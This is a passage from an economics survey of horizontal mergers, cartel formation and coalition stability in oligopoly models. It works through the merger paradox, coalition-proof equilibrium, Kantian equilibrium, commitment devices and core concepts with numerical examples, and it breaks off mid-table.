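A merger may save money as well as reduce competition. Suppose two of the five firms merge and close one plant. Before counting any saving in fixed costs, their joint profit falls by 126, from 450 to 324, and total surplus falls by 49.5. The merger is therefore profitable only if closing the plant saves more than 126. A saving between 49.5 and 126 would benefit society as a whole but leave the merging firms worse off, a possibility that Salant and colleagues had already identified.

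The firms can also save by moving production from a high-cost plant to a low-cost one. In Milenković's market of 24 firms, two firms gain by merging only if one's unit cost is at least 23% higher than the other's. At 25% the high-cost firm would produce nothing even without a merger, so the exception covers only a firm that is already close to leaving the market. The range is this narrow partly because the merger has little effect on price. Reisinger and Zenger show in *The Competitive Effects of Mergers with Cournot Competition* that, when unit costs are constant but possibly unequal, the price effect of a merger depends only on the number of firms and the smaller merging firm's market share. With straight-line demand, the price rises by the smaller firm's margin divided by the original number of firms. In the example of five identical firms, each has a margin of 15, so a merger of two raises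 the price by 15/5 = 3, from 45 to 48.

*Oligopoly and the Incentive for Horizontal Merger* (Perry and Porter, 1985) drops the assumption that each extra unit costs the same to make. When unit costs are constant, one plant can make any quantity as cheaply as several, so a coalition gains nothing from having more plants than its rivals. When each plant's marginal cost rises with its output, a coalition with several plants can produce more cheaply than an outsider with one. Rising marginal cost also makes it more expensive for outsiders to expand. If marginal cost rises d times as steeply as the price falls, the k outsiders together replace only k/(k + 1 + d) of each unit that the coalition withholds.

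With a large enough d, even two firms can gain. How large it has to be is a matter of arithmetic, and Heywood and McGinty (2007), in *Mergers among leaders and mergers among followers*, give the figures for two firms that merge in Cournot markets of different sizes:

| Firms in the market | Marginal cost must rise this many times as steeply as price falls |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4.50 |
| 6 | 10.42 |
| 8 | 16.40 |
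| 10 | 22.38 |

If marginal cost in the running example starts at 30 and rises with output, two of the five firms gain by cutting output together only when the slope of marginal cost is at least about 7.5. At that slope, each firm makes 6.7 units in the Cournot equilibrium, and its marginal cost rises from 30 on the first unit to 80 on the last. Three firms need a slope of a little over 2. Four firms just break even when marginal cost is constant, so they gain with any upward slope.

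For two firms to gain, marginal cost must usually rise more steeply than Heywood and McGinty consider realistic. In *Convex Costs and the Merger Paradox Revisited* (2007), they found that for reasonable slopes, the market share a group needs is close to what it needs when marginal cost is constant. Outsiders still benefit from the group's restraint, and the merger paradox rules out a larger share of possible mergers if firms have to join one at a time. Rising marginal costs therefore matter most for coalitions that already include most of the industry, or for industries where plants are near full capacity.

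### A coalition that moves first

So far the coalition and the outsiders have chosen their outputs at the same time. Suppose instead that the coalition commits to an output first, and the outsiders see it and respond. Economists call this Stackelberg leadership, after Heinrich von Stackelberg. The coalition now takes into account how the outsiders will respond before it chooses.

For a coalition output of S, the outsiders' responses leave a margin of (a − c − bS)/(n − s + 1). The coalition's profit, S times this margin, is greatest at S = (a − c)/2b, whatever the number of members. The joint profit is then

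(a − c)²/(4b(n − s + 1)).

Currarini and Marini's comparison of the two cases implies that a coalition earns at least as much when it moves first as when all firms move at once, because it could always commit to the output it would have chosen in the simultaneous case and get the same response from the other firms.

It is also never less than the members earned in the original Cournot equilibrium. That comparison requires (n + 1)² to be at least 4s(n − s + 1). The numbers s and n − s + 1 add up to n + 1, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is greatest when they are equal, so the condition always holds. The coalition breaks even only when s = (n + 1)/2. In the running example the leading coalition always makes 45 units:

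| Firms in the coalition | Their combined output before | Combined output as leader | Price | Each member | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 45 | 39 | 405 | 81 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | 41.25 | 253 | 127 |
| 3 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 225 | 225 |
| 4 | 60 | 45 | 52.5 | 253 | 506 |
| 5 | 75 | 45 | 75 | 405 | – |

A coalition of two gains by raising its output from 30 units to 45. The outsiders produce less in response, but the price still falls. The gain comes from moving first, since a single firm that could do so would earn 405 alone, more than each member earns when two share the lead. Only coalitions with more than (n + 1)/2 members gain by cutting output, which in this market means four or five firms. Moving first thus removes the losses that Salant and colleagues found, but small groups still do not gain by cutting output.

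The coalition also needs a way to commit to its output. When four firms lead with 45 units, the outsider makes 22.5. The coalition's best response to that output is 33.75 units, so it would like to cut further once the outsider has chosen. If it could, and the outsider knew this, the outcome would be that of the simultaneous game, where four firms gain nothing. Building or closing capacity in public might serve as a commitment, but an announcement that the coalition can easily reverse would not.

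Whether firms gain by merging also depends on which firms set output first. Heywood and McGinty studied markets where several firms lead, the rest follow, and marginal costs rise with output. With four leaders and six followers, two leaders gain by merging once marginal cost is 1.21 times as steep as demand. For two followers, or two firms in an ordinary ten-firm Cournot market, marginal cost must be about 22 times as steep. *Leading and Merging* finds that a merger between a leader and followers is always profitable when marginal costs rise with output. The followers often do better by joining than by staying out, and the merger can harm the firms it excludes, so the free-rider problem can disappear.

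Information inside the coalition can have a similar effect. Huck, Konrad and Müller, in *Profitable Horizontal Mergers without Cost Advantages*, treat a merged firm as a complex organisation instead of a single decision-maker. Suppose two of the five firms merge but remain separate divisions, each maximising its own profit. The second division sees the first one's output before choosing its own, while the outsiders see neither division's output before choosing theirs. The divisions make about 25.7 and 12.9 units, and their joint profit is 496, compared with 450 before the merger. Here too the coalition gains by expanding output, and the price falls from 45 to about 42.9.

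The calculations also assume that outsiders stay separate. Currarini and Marini describe outsiders that respond to a coalition by forming their own. If two of the five firms combine and the other three follow, the market has two sellers that each earn 900. The first two firms then earn 450 each and the other three earn 300 each, all more than in the Cournot equilibrium. A small coalition can therefore profit if it prompts its rivals to combine, though each rival would prefer to stay out while the others combine.

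### Prices instead of quantities

In *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition* (1985), Deneckere and Davidson assume that firms set prices instead of quantities and sell similar rather than identical products, so a firm that charges slightly more than its rivals keeps some of its customers. Under these assumptions, coalitions of any size can gain.

A numerical example shows why. Five firms sell different brands and have no production costs. Each firm sells

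47 − 3 × its own price + ½ × the sum of the other four prices.

In equilibrium each firm charges 11.75 and earns about 414. If two firms set their prices together, each takes into account that some of the customers it loses will buy the other's brand. If the outsiders kept their prices at 11.75, the two would charge about 12.9 and earn 418 each. But the outsiders now face less price competition, so they raise their prices too. In the new equilibrium the two charge 13 and earn 422.5 each, and the outsiders charge 12 and earn 432 each.

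In the Cournot market, outsiders responded to a coalition's output cut by producing more, which pushed the price back down and wiped out the members' gain. When firms compete on price, outsiders respond to a coalition's price increase by raising their own prices, which adds to the members' gain. The outsiders still do better than the members, so the free-rider problem remains.

This result requires both price-setting and differentiated products. With identical goods and equal unit costs, price-setting firms earn no profit as long as two independent sellers remain, so a coalition that leaves out even one firm gains nothing. If products differ but firms still choose quantities, the paradox weakens as the products become less alike, according to work by Gelves that Milenković summarises. An outsider's extra output harms the coalition less when buyers see the products as poor substitutes.

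### Firms that meet in several markets

Chakrabarti, Gilles and Lazarova (2020), in *Stability of cartels in Multimarket Cournot oligopolies*, studied firms that compete in more than one market. In their model, three firms sell in two markets, such as two regions, or a chain of shops and a website. Demand in each market is linear, and a firm's cost is half the square of its total output across both. They found that, for a range of market sizes, a cartel of the same two firms in both markets is the only arrangement that no group of firms would want to change, assuming the other firms changed nothing.

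The effect is small when the two markets are the same size. In a single market with these costs, two of the three firms lose about 1.4% of their profit by forming a cartel. In two equal markets, they gain about 0.4% by forming a cartel in both, while the outsider gains 19%.

The exception arises because costs link the two markets. A firm that sells more in one market also raises its marginal cost in the other, so an outsider that expands in both sees its marginal cost rise twice as fast. With two equal markets, the calculation is the same as for a single market with marginal costs twice as steep, which makes the exception a variant of Perry and Porter's. If unit costs are constant, the markets are independent and the exception disappears, so selling in several markets does not by itself make a small coalition profitable in this model.

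## Whether a joint deviation holds in a single play

The profit calculations so far assume that coalition members produce the agreed outputs. Suppose instead that the firms can talk beforehand but cannot sign a contract, and that they choose their outputs simultaneously and only once. Any member can then break the agreement, and the other firms have no later chance to respond.

If the five firms in the running example agree on 9 units each, any one firm's best response to the other four's 36 units is (90 − 36)/2 = 27 units. Making 27 units instead of 9 lowers the price from 75 to 57 but raises the firm's profit from 405 to 729. A member of a smaller coalition can also gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose three firms agree on 10 units each while the two outsiders stay at 15. A member that makes 20 units instead earns 400 rather than 300. The other two members then earn 200 each, less than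 the 225 they would have earned with no agreement.

When the outsiders keep their Cournot outputs, an agreement among s firms multiplies each member's profit by (s + 1)²/(4s). A member that cheats multiplies its own profit by the same factor a second time, so the gain from cheating grows with the value of the agreement:

| Firms in the agreement | Profit of each if all comply | Profit of one that cheats | Profit of each other member |
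|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 253 | 285 | 190 |
| 3 | 300 | 400 | 200 |
| 4 | 352 | 549 | 220 |
| 5 | 405 | 729 | 243 |

Game theorists have tried to say more exactly which agreements this incentive rules out.

### Strong Nash equilibrium

In 1959 the game theorist Robert Aumann extended Nash's equilibrium condition from single players to groups. A strategy profile is a strong Nash equilibrium if no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their strategies together while everyone else's strategies stay the same. A coalition can be a single player or all the players, so every strong equilibrium is both a Nash equilibrium and at least weakly Pareto optimal.

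The standard Cournot game has no strong equilibrium. The Cournot equilibrium is the only candidate, because at any other profile some firm gains by changing its output alone. But any two firms can both earn more than at the Cournot equilibrium by cutting output together while the others keep theirs unchanged.

Nastych (2019), in *Strong Nash equilibrium for oligopoly with quantity and price settings*, showed that with general smooth demand and cost functions, a Cournot equilibrium is strong if and only if it is also a competitive equilibrium, meaning that price equals marginal cost. A firm holds back output only because extra units lower the price on its existing sales, so price can equal marginal cost for a firm that is producing something only if its output has no effect on the price at that point. Five small exporters selling into a world market would meet this condition, since even together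 they could not move the price. Where output does affect the price, a small joint cut always raises the firms' profits.

Nastych also found that no strong equilibrium exists when firms set prices, and concluded that firms have an incentive to collude or merge in most cases. The conclusion about mergers goes too far, because Aumann's definition keeps the outsiders' strategies fixed. In a linear Cournot market with five firms, two firms that merge lose once the outsiders adjust. The lack of a strong equilibrium means only that some group would gain from an output cut that the outsiders did not anticipate.

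### Coalition-proof equilibrium

Many games have no strong equilibrium, and Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why the concept may be too strict. Mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium, because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. However, either player would then gain by defecting again. Moreno and Wooders argue that an agreement should not be rejected because of a joint deviation that a player would then gain by abandoning.

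Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, built this idea into a definition. They had in mind players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments, so that an agreement means something only if it is self-enforcing. The definition starts with single players and works up to larger groups:

- A change made by one player always counts as self-enforcing.
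- A joint deviation by a larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group of its own members has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits all of them.
- A profile is a coalition-proof equilibrium if no coalition, including the coalition of everyone, has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members.

This is still a stricter test than Nash's. Moreno and Wooders give a game in which three players each choose heads or tails. If all three choices match, the first two players win a penny each and the third loses two. Otherwise, the first two lose a penny each and the third wins two. Heads for the first two and tails for the third is a Nash equilibrium, since neither of the first two can produce a match alone. But if they both switch to tails, they win, and neither then wants to change. Their joint deviation is self-enforcing, so this equilibrium is not coalition-proof,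 and neither are any of the game's other Nash equilibria.

In the Cournot game, joint cuts fail the test. Take any coalition of s firms in the running example, with each outsider making 15 units. For a joint deviation to be self-enforcing, every member must be at its best response, or that member would change its output alone. The members are therefore in a smaller Cournot market of their own, in which the outsiders have already supplied 15(5 − s) units. The equilibrium output of each member in that market is

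(90 − 15(5 − s))/(s + 1) = 15(s + 1)/(s + 1) = 15.

Members of a coalition can rely on each other only to keep producing their current output. No coalition therefore has a self-enforcing deviation, so the Cournot equilibrium is coalition-proof, although every firm would earn 80% more at the joint maximum. It is also the only coalition-proof equilibrium, since a coalition-proof profile must be a Nash equilibrium. Bernheim and Whinston (1987) established this result for Cournot oligopolists in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II*.

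A sequence of moves shows how an agreement would break down during the firms' discussions, though the definition does not require one. Suppose the firms start from 9 units each and revise their plans in turn, each taking the others' latest plans as given. The first moves to 27, the second to 18, the third to 13.5, the fourth to 11.25 and the fifth to about 10.1. The first firm now faces more output from the others than before and drops to about 18.6. As the rounds continue, all five plans approach 15.

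Moreno and Wooders pointed out that players who talk can also agree to follow a shared random signal. In the game of heads and tails, the first two players can toss a coin together and both play whatever comes up, which leaves the third unable to predict them. With this option the game does have a coalition-proof agreement. For linear Cournot firms a shared signal makes no difference. Suppose a signal tells each firm what to produce, and let d be the amount by which a firm's instruction differs from 15. The firm will follow the instruction only if d equals minus the total difference D that it expects across all five firms. Multiplying both sides by d, averaging over signals and adding up over the firms gives

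average of the sum of d² = −(average of D²).

The left side cannot be negative and the right side cannot be positive, so both are zero and every firm always makes 15 units.

### Curved demand, unequal costs and several equilibria

The proof for five identical firms uses straight-line demand, but the conclusion holds more generally in games with two properties. The first is strategic substitutes, which here means that a firm's best response never rises when its rivals produce more. The second is monotone externalities, which here means that a firm never gains when its rivals produce more. Yi (1999), in *On the Coalition-Proofness of the Pareto Frontier*, proved for a class of such games that a Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof if no other Nash equilibrium is better for everyone. Quartieri and Shinohara (2015), in *Coalition-proofness in a class of games with strategic substitutes*, proved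 that in a broader class every Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof.

Shinohara (2020), in *Coalitional equilibria in non-cooperative games with strategic substitutes*, gives a short proof of a closely related result. Suppose a coalition leaves a Nash equilibrium, all its members gain, and each plays a best response in the new profile.

1. Each member must face less output from its rivals than before. If it faced as much or more, it could have earned at least its new profit in the old equilibrium by choosing its new output then, and it would have done so.
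2. Since the outsiders have not changed their outputs, at least one member must have cut its own.
3. That member now faces less rival output, so its best response cannot be lower than before. It could not have cut, which contradicts the second step.

A joint cut can therefore be profitable for all its members or safe from cheating by each of them, but not both.

The result also means that coalition-proofness cannot help choose among several equilibria. In the earlier example with a fixed cost of 300, all 25 equilibria are coalition-proof. Each active firm earns 24 after the fixed cost when four are active and 600 when two are. If two of four active firms closed, the other two would gain, but the two that closed would earn nothing, and without payments between firms they have no reason to agree.

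Shinohara weakened the test by assuming that a member of the deviating coalition can cheat only by returning to its old output. This makes cheating less attractive. At 9 units each, a firm that returns to 15 earns 585 instead of 729, but that is still more than the 405 it earns by complying. At 14 units each, it earns 285 by returning and 280 by complying. Shinohara proved that no profitable joint deviation passes even this weaker test under a slightly stronger form of strategic substitutes, which the linear Cournot game satisfies. Some do pass in other games with strategic substitutes, but Shinohara doubts that the weaker test describes self-enforcement at all, because real members could choose any output.

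### Firms that submit supply schedules

In some markets, such as electricity auctions, each firm submits a supply function, a schedule of how much it will sell at each price. *Coalition-proof supply function equilibria in oligopoly* (Delgado and Moreno, 2004) studies this kind of competition, assuming that no firm offers less as the price rises. The game has many Nash equilibria, with prices ranging from just above the competitive level up to the Cournot price. In the running example, that means any price above 30 and up to 45.

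For instance, suppose each of the five firms offers 10 + 0.15p units at price p. The market clears at 40, where each firm sells 16 units and earns 160. A firm that holds back one unit raises the price by only about 0.63, because the other four sell more as the price rises. Holding back output therefore gains a firm less than in the Cournot game, and each firm does best by letting the price settle at 40.

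If the firms all switch to schedules that offer 15 units at any price, each earns 225, and no group can gain by a further self-enforcing change. Delgado and Moreno proved that, with linear demand, constant unit costs and at least three firms, every firm earns more at the Cournot outcome than in any other equilibrium of the game. The Cournot outcome is therefore the only one that a coalition-proof equilibrium can produce. Firms that can talk but cannot make binding commitments raise the price to the Cournot level but not above it.

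The result has exceptions. With two firms, the outcome in which one leads and the other follows is also coalition-proof. In the running example, the leader earns 1,012.5, compared with 900 at the Cournot outcome, so it would not agree to switch. Delgado and Moreno found other exceptions with three firms, when demand is curved or when the firms' costs differ enough. In these cases too, some firm earns more than it would at the Cournot outcome.

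The assumption that schedules rise with price matters more. Suppose each of the five firms could commit to selling 21 − 0.15p units, selling less at higher prices. The market then clears at a price of 60, and each firm sells 12 units and earns 360. If one firm sells an extra unit, the lower price makes the other four sell more too, so the price drops by 2.5 instead of 1. The loss on the firm's existing sales cancels the benefit of the extra unit, and no firm gains by changing its schedule alone. Collusion is then a Nash equilibrium of a single play, because the schedules contain the response to cheating. Delgado and Moreno left such schedules out because firms in many markets cannot commit to them and some markets ban them. The Spanish electricity market, for example, does not allow a firm to offer less at a higher price.

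### Who may respond to a deviation

Under Bernheim and colleagues' definition, only members of the deviating coalition can deviate further. This is a strong assumption, because a member that wants to cheat might do so with an outsider, and outsiders who hear of a planned output cut might change their own plans.

In the Cournot game, it doesn't matter whether outsiders may join in. At every profile except the Cournot equilibrium, some firm gains by changing its output alone. If such a change counts as final, no joint cut is safe, regardless of which other groups could also break it. Outsiders who learn of the plan only make it less attractive. If three firms plan to make 10 units each and both outsiders find out, each outsider makes 20 units, its best response to the other four firms' outputs, and the three earn 200 each instead of 300.

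Whether the joint deviation holds depends on whether anyone can respond when a single firm changes its output. Under the definition nobody can, because a coalition of one contains no smaller group. Now suppose the other four firms could see that one had moved from 9 units to 27 and could revise their own outputs before selling anything. If the firms kept responding in turn until they were all back at 15 units, the first firm would earn 225. A firm that foresaw this would stay at 9 units, because it earns 405 by complying. Cournot mentioned this kind of foresight but did not pursue it.

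The strict rule is therefore right for firms that commit to outputs without seeing one another's choices. Moreno and Wooders describe their version this way, with a mediator who sends each player a recommendation in a sealed envelope and no communication after the envelopes are open. The rule is less convincing where firms can watch one another and adjust before the market clears, because the other firms can then respond to a secret change.

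### Kantian equilibrium

Some economists have kept the single play but questioned whether a firm must take its rivals' outputs as given. In *Kantian Equilibrium*, Roemer (2010) instead has each player consider what would happen if all the players changed their contributions by the same factor. A profile is a Kantian equilibrium if no player would like any such change. The name refers to Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could want everyone to follow.

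Applied to the Cournot firms, the question is whether a firm making q units would prefer every firm to multiply its output by some number r. If total output is Q, the firm's profit would become

rq × (90 − rQ),

which is greatest when rQ = 45. No firm wants a change, therefore, when total output is already 45. Leaving aside the case where nobody produces, the Kantian equilibria are all the ways of dividing 45 units among the firms. Nine units each is one of them. So is a profile in which one firm makes all 45 units, because a firm that makes nothing still makes nothing after any proportional change.

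Roemer's general finding that Kantian equilibria are Pareto efficient holds here among the firms, but it does not determine how they share the profit or guarantee that they divide production sensibly when costs differ. With unit costs of 30 and 45, the first firm would want a total output of 45 units and the second 37.5, so they cannot both produce in a Kantian equilibrium. The idle firm may be the one with the lower cost. The second firm alone making 37.5 units is a Kantian equilibrium with a profit of about 1,406, although the first firm alone could earn 2,025. This problem arises because unit costs are constant. If marginal cost rises with output, the firms that produce must have equal marginal costs in a Kantian equilibrium, as they would under a single owner.

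The larger assumption is that the other firms reason in the same way. A firm that makes 9 units because it would want everyone to do so still gives its rivals a chance to earn 729. Long (2016), in *Kant-Nash Equilibria in a Quantity-Setting Oligopoly*, studies markets that contain both Kantian firms and ordinary profit-maximisers. Suppose three of the five firms apply Kant's question only among themselves and take the other two firms' outputs as given. They produce the same total as a three-firm coalition would. If the other two give their best responses, each Kantian firm earns 169 and each ordinary firm 506. In this market the Kantian rule therefore pays only if all five firms follow it.

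Roemer (2017), in *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*, gives a reason to expect such reasoning. He draws on Michael Tomasello's experiments with infants and chimpanzees, which suggest that humans have a special capacity for joint intentionality, or acting together on a shared purpose. That evidence concerns people with a common task, whereas managers of competing firms may not see their rivals as partners. If they do, their shared purpose leaves out the buyers, who lose more than the firms gain.

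### Virtual bargaining

*Collusion in Bertrand vs. Cournot Competition* (Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater, 2018) models self-interested firms that do not communicate but use "virtual bargaining". Each firm imagines the agreements the two could reach if they could negotiate, and acts on the one it expects they would choose.

For each imagined agreement, a firm considers its profit if its rival keeps to the agreement and its profit if its rival instead gives the best response to the firm's own part of it. The lower of the two is the firm's "worst payoff". An agreement is feasible if neither firm could raise its worst payoff by changing its own part alone. The firms use Nash's bargaining solution to pick one of the feasible agreements, with each firm's lowest worst payoff among those agreements as its fallback.

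In the running example with two firms, each makes 22.5 units at the joint maximum and earns 1,012.5. If one firm keeps to 22.5 units and its rival gives its best response, 33.75 units, the first earns only about 759, less than the 900 it would earn in the Cournot equilibrium. The first firm could do better by planning on 45 units. Its rival's best response to that is 22.5 units, so the first firm is guaranteed 1,012.5 whether its rival sticks to the joint maximum or gives its best response. The joint maximum is therefore not feasible.

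The feasible agreements range from 30 units each to 45 units for one firm and 22.5 for the other. With equal bargaining power, the firms choose 30 each, so virtual bargaining leads to the Cournot equilibrium. Melkonyan and colleagues note that the result could differ if one firm had more bargaining power. Even then the firms would not collude, because every other feasible agreement has total output above 60 units and a price below the Cournot price.

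Price competition gives a different answer. Suppose two firms with no production costs sell different brands, and each sells

42 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price.

In the Nash equilibrium both firms charge 14 and earn 392, while at the joint maximum both charge 21 and earn 441. Virtual bargaining leads them to charge 15 and earn 405. If one firm charges 15 and its rival responds by charging 14.25, the first still earns 393.75, slightly more than in the Nash equilibrium. Raising the price a little is safe because the rival's best response is to raise its own price too. But in the Cournot market, a firm that cuts output from 30 units to 29 earns less than in the Nash equilibrium if its rival responds, because the rival produces more.

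Melkonyan and colleagues designed the theory partly to explain why researchers find more collusion when firms compete on price than when they compete on quantity, so its agreement with that pattern is not an independent test. The theory also requires each firm to be sure of its own compliance while doubting its rival's, and it can recommend a strategy that is worse than another whatever the rival does. Their analysis of price and quantity competition covers only two firms. For quantity competition, at least, assuming that firms reason this way does not change the standard prediction.

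### Conditional commitments

Firms could also remove the temptation to cheat by giving up their freedom to choose output. Each firm's commitment must depend on what the others commit to, because a simple promise to make 9 units leaves the other firms free to make more.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, modelled such commitments for two players. Each player hands its decision to a device, such as an agent, a contract or a computer program, which chooses a strategy after observing the other player's device. In one example, each side in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer but is aggressive towards a tough one. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, both sides hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium, and they cooperate even though they play only once.

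Conditional commitments can easily contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each commitment device respond to the rival's device, not to the price or output it leads to. For the shops, every permitted advertisement must lead to a definite price for each possible advertisement by the other shop. They also let each player play the original game without using a device.

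Two Cournot firms could each use a device that makes 22.5 units if the rival has chosen the same device and 30 units otherwise. If both choose it, each earns 1,012.5. A firm that chooses anything else faces a rival making 30 units and can earn at most 900, so neither gains by switching. Five firms could do the same with devices that make 9 units if all five have chosen them and 15 units if not. Each firm then earns 405, while a firm that chooses anything else earns at most 225.

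The main theorem is much broader, so it predicts little. With a rich enough set of devices, the two players can reach any feasible pair of payoffs in which each gets at least what it could guarantee itself against a rival trying to hold its payoff down. A Cournot firm cannot guarantee itself a profit, because a rival making 90 units drives the price down to unit cost. Commitments of this kind therefore make collusion possible, but they also allow an equilibrium in which each firm makes 40 units and earns 400, less than half its Cournot profit. In that equilibrium, each firm's device commits it to making 90 units if the rival chooses a different device.

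In the preliminary draft *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) asks where commitment devices come from and treats the rules for making commitments as a design problem. Xiong proves that a suitable protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, and contrasts this result with the earlier folk theorem.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices are mathematical constructs which may not be "natural" in real life. The devices would be hard for firms choosing output to use, because each firm must be able to inspect its rivals' commitments before production starts, trust that nobody can alter them afterwards, and know that the output delivered will match. The closest everyday example is a shop's public promise to match any competitor's price. Kalai and colleagues cite two papers from 1986 showing that such promises can make the monopoly price each seller's best choice whatever the others do.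 A mutual promise to restrict output is harder to keep without a contract. Kalai and colleagues include legal contracts among their examples of conditional commitments, since each side commits to honour the contract on condition that the other does. Such a contract is much the same as the "formal engagement" that Cournot thought necessary.

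## Stability when agreements are binding

Suppose the five firms can sign a court-enforced contract that prevents members from producing more than their quotas. No firm has to sign, and a member may withdraw openly. In an industry-wide cartel with equal shares, each firm earns 405, so a firm will leave if it expects to earn more than that outside.

A firm's profit after leaving an agreement depends on how the other firms respond. The test for coalition-proofness treats the other firms' outputs as fixed when a group deviates. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, argue that this makes no sense when a deviation means breaking off negotiations, because the others know that the talks have failed and choose new outputs. Theories of binding agreements therefore differ mainly in how they assume a departing firm expects the others to respond.

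### The core

The core is the set of ways to divide the cartel's profit of 2,025 that no coalition can improve on by leaving. Let v(S) be the total profit a coalition S would earn on its own. A division is in the core if the members of every coalition S together receive at least v(S). If the core is empty, some coalition can earn more by leaving, however the firms divide the profit.

The definition is straightforward when outsiders cannot affect what a group earns. In a Cournot market they can, so v(S) requires an assumption about them. Currarini and Marini review the main assumptions, each of which has its own version of the core. For the running example they give these results:

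| What a single leaver expects of the other four | Leaver's profit | Version of the core | Divisions of the 2,025 in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| They flood the market | 0 | alpha | Any |
| They split up into separate firms | 225 | gamma | Any that gives each firm at least 225 |
| They stay together as one seller | 900 | delta | None |
| They split up, and respond after the leaver has set its output | 405 | lambda | Equal shares only |

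The alpha-core counts only the profit a coalition can guarantee itself. If one firm leaves, the other four can make 90 units and drive the price down to unit cost, so the leaver can't guarantee itself any profit. The beta-core lets the leavers choose their output after seeing the others' output, but this doesn't help if the others are already making 90 units. Equal shares are therefore stable, but so is a division that gives one firm the entire joint profit of 2,025.

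Flooding the market would also cost the other four all their profit, and Ray and Vohra see no reason why those firms should behave in such a "bloodthirsty fashion". With two firms, the alpha-core includes a division that gives one firm 100 and the other 1,925. The first firm would reject this because it can expect its Cournot profit of 900 if it breaks off the talks.

The gamma-core assumes that when a coalition leaves, the remaining firms stop colluding altogether. The coalition is then one of the partial cartels that Salant and colleagues studied, and in this market no such cartel earns more than 225 per member. A division is therefore stable as long as it gives every firm at least 225, and one firm could receive as much as 1,125. Currarini and Marini prove that with linear demand and equal, constant unit costs, equal shares are in the gamma-core for any number of firms. The merger paradox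 therefore helps to hold a complete cartel together, since any group that leaves becomes a small cartel, which is unprofitable.

If the other four firms stay together, a firm that leaves becomes one of two sellers and earns 900. To keep all five firms from leaving, the cartel would have to pay out 4,500. Two firms could also gain by leaving together, since they would earn 450 each. The delta-core is empty in any linear market with three or more identical firms.

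In 1983, Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz proposed two games that make the gamma and delta assumptions more concrete. In both, every firm names the group it wants to belong to. Under the gamma rule, a group forms only if all its members have named exactly that group, so a single refusal dissolves the agreement. Under the delta rule, the firms that named the same group stay together even if another firm in that group refuses.

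This suggests that firms could protect an industry-wide cartel with a clause making the contract void unless all of them sign. The clause would deter a firm from leaving only if the others then competed individually. In the running example, the four remaining firms would earn 225 each whether they did so or formed a new cartel. With six firms, the remaining five would earn 180 each in a new cartel but only 165 each competing individually, so they would have a reason to sign another contract at once. A firm that foresaw this would leave, because it would earn 900 outside the cartel and only 337.5 inside.

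In the lambda-core, firms that leave the agreement become Stackelberg leaders. Any firm that leaves alone can earn 405, which is exactly an equal share of the joint profit, so equal division is the only stable one. Groups of two to four firms would earn less than 405 per member, so they cannot gain by leaving together.

### When leavers are unsure

The other four firms might also form two or three groups. A firm that leaves alone earns 900 if the others form one group, 506 if they form two, 324 if they form three and 225 if they stay separate. It earns 405 in the five-firm cartel, so it gains by leaving only if the others form one or two groups.

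Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2012), in *Cooperative oligopoly games with boundedly rational firms*, assume that firms cannot work out which grouping will result. Four firms can group themselves in 15 ways, and this number grows very quickly as the number of firms increases. In their main model, a leaver assigns a probability to each grouping, with a higher probability for groupings that earn the others more. They prove that the core is non-empty when there are enough firms.

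With five firms, the industry-wide cartel is unstable even if a leaver is unsure how the other four will group themselves. If it treats all 15 possible groupings as equally likely, it will make about 21 units and expect to earn 436, so it leaves. Under a similar assumption, the industry-wide cartel is unstable with three to ten identical firms and stable with eleven. When more firms remain, they are likely to form more groups, which makes leaving less attractive. A firm that cannot predict its rivals' response may therefore stay in a cartel that it would leave if it were sure they would stay together.

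Staying in a cartel can also be worthwhile if firms that leave lose access to something it has. In *Cartel Formation in Cournot Competition with Asymmetric Costs* (2021), one firm has a cheaper technology, which the other firms can use only while they are in a cartel with it. Firms that leave expect the rest to stay together, as in the delta-core. Suppose four firms have a unit cost of 75 and the fifth has a unit cost of 50. The full cartel earns 1,225. The low-cost firm would earn about 1,003 by leaving, but each of the others would earn only about 44, so the cartel can pay all five firms enough to stay. In the running example, where the ordinary unit cost is 30, even a unit cost of zero would not give one firm a large enough advantage to keep the cartel together.

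### Leaving and joining one firm at a time

The core tests an industry-wide cartel against every group of firms that might leave. D'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, proposed a simpler test that applies to cartels of any size but considers only one firm's move at a time. Under this test, a cartel is stable if no member would earn more by leaving while the others stay (internal stability) and no outsider would earn more by joining (external stability).

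When the cartel and the outsiders choose their outputs simultaneously, every cartel in the running example fails the test of internal stability:

| Members | Profit of each member | Profit of a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 162 | 225 |
| 3 | 169 | 324 |
| 4 | 225 | 506 |
| 5 | 405 | 900 |

In a linear market with identical firms, the only stable cartel is one between the two firms of a duopoly. If either firm leaves, no cartel remains to restrict output and raise the price it receives.

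In the larger cartels, a firm gains by leaving and free-riding, because the remaining members still hold back output and it can sell more at the higher price. The economist George Stigler described the same difficulty with mergers in 1950. As d'Aspremont and colleagues quote him, the promoter of a merger can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

D'Aspremont and colleagues thought this argument was incomplete, because a firm that leaves also lowers the price. They studied a cartel that sets the price while the outsiders, known as the competitive fringe, take that price as given and produce until their marginal cost equals it. Marginal cost rises with output in their model. If it were constant, as in the running example, the outsiders would supply any amount at a price of 30, so the cartel could not raise the price above that.

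In one of their examples, n firms face a demand of n(1 − p), and producing q units costs each firm q²/2. With five firms, profits are as follows, measured so that each firm earns 100 when all of them take the price as given:

| Members | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 102 |
| 2 | 104 | 109 |
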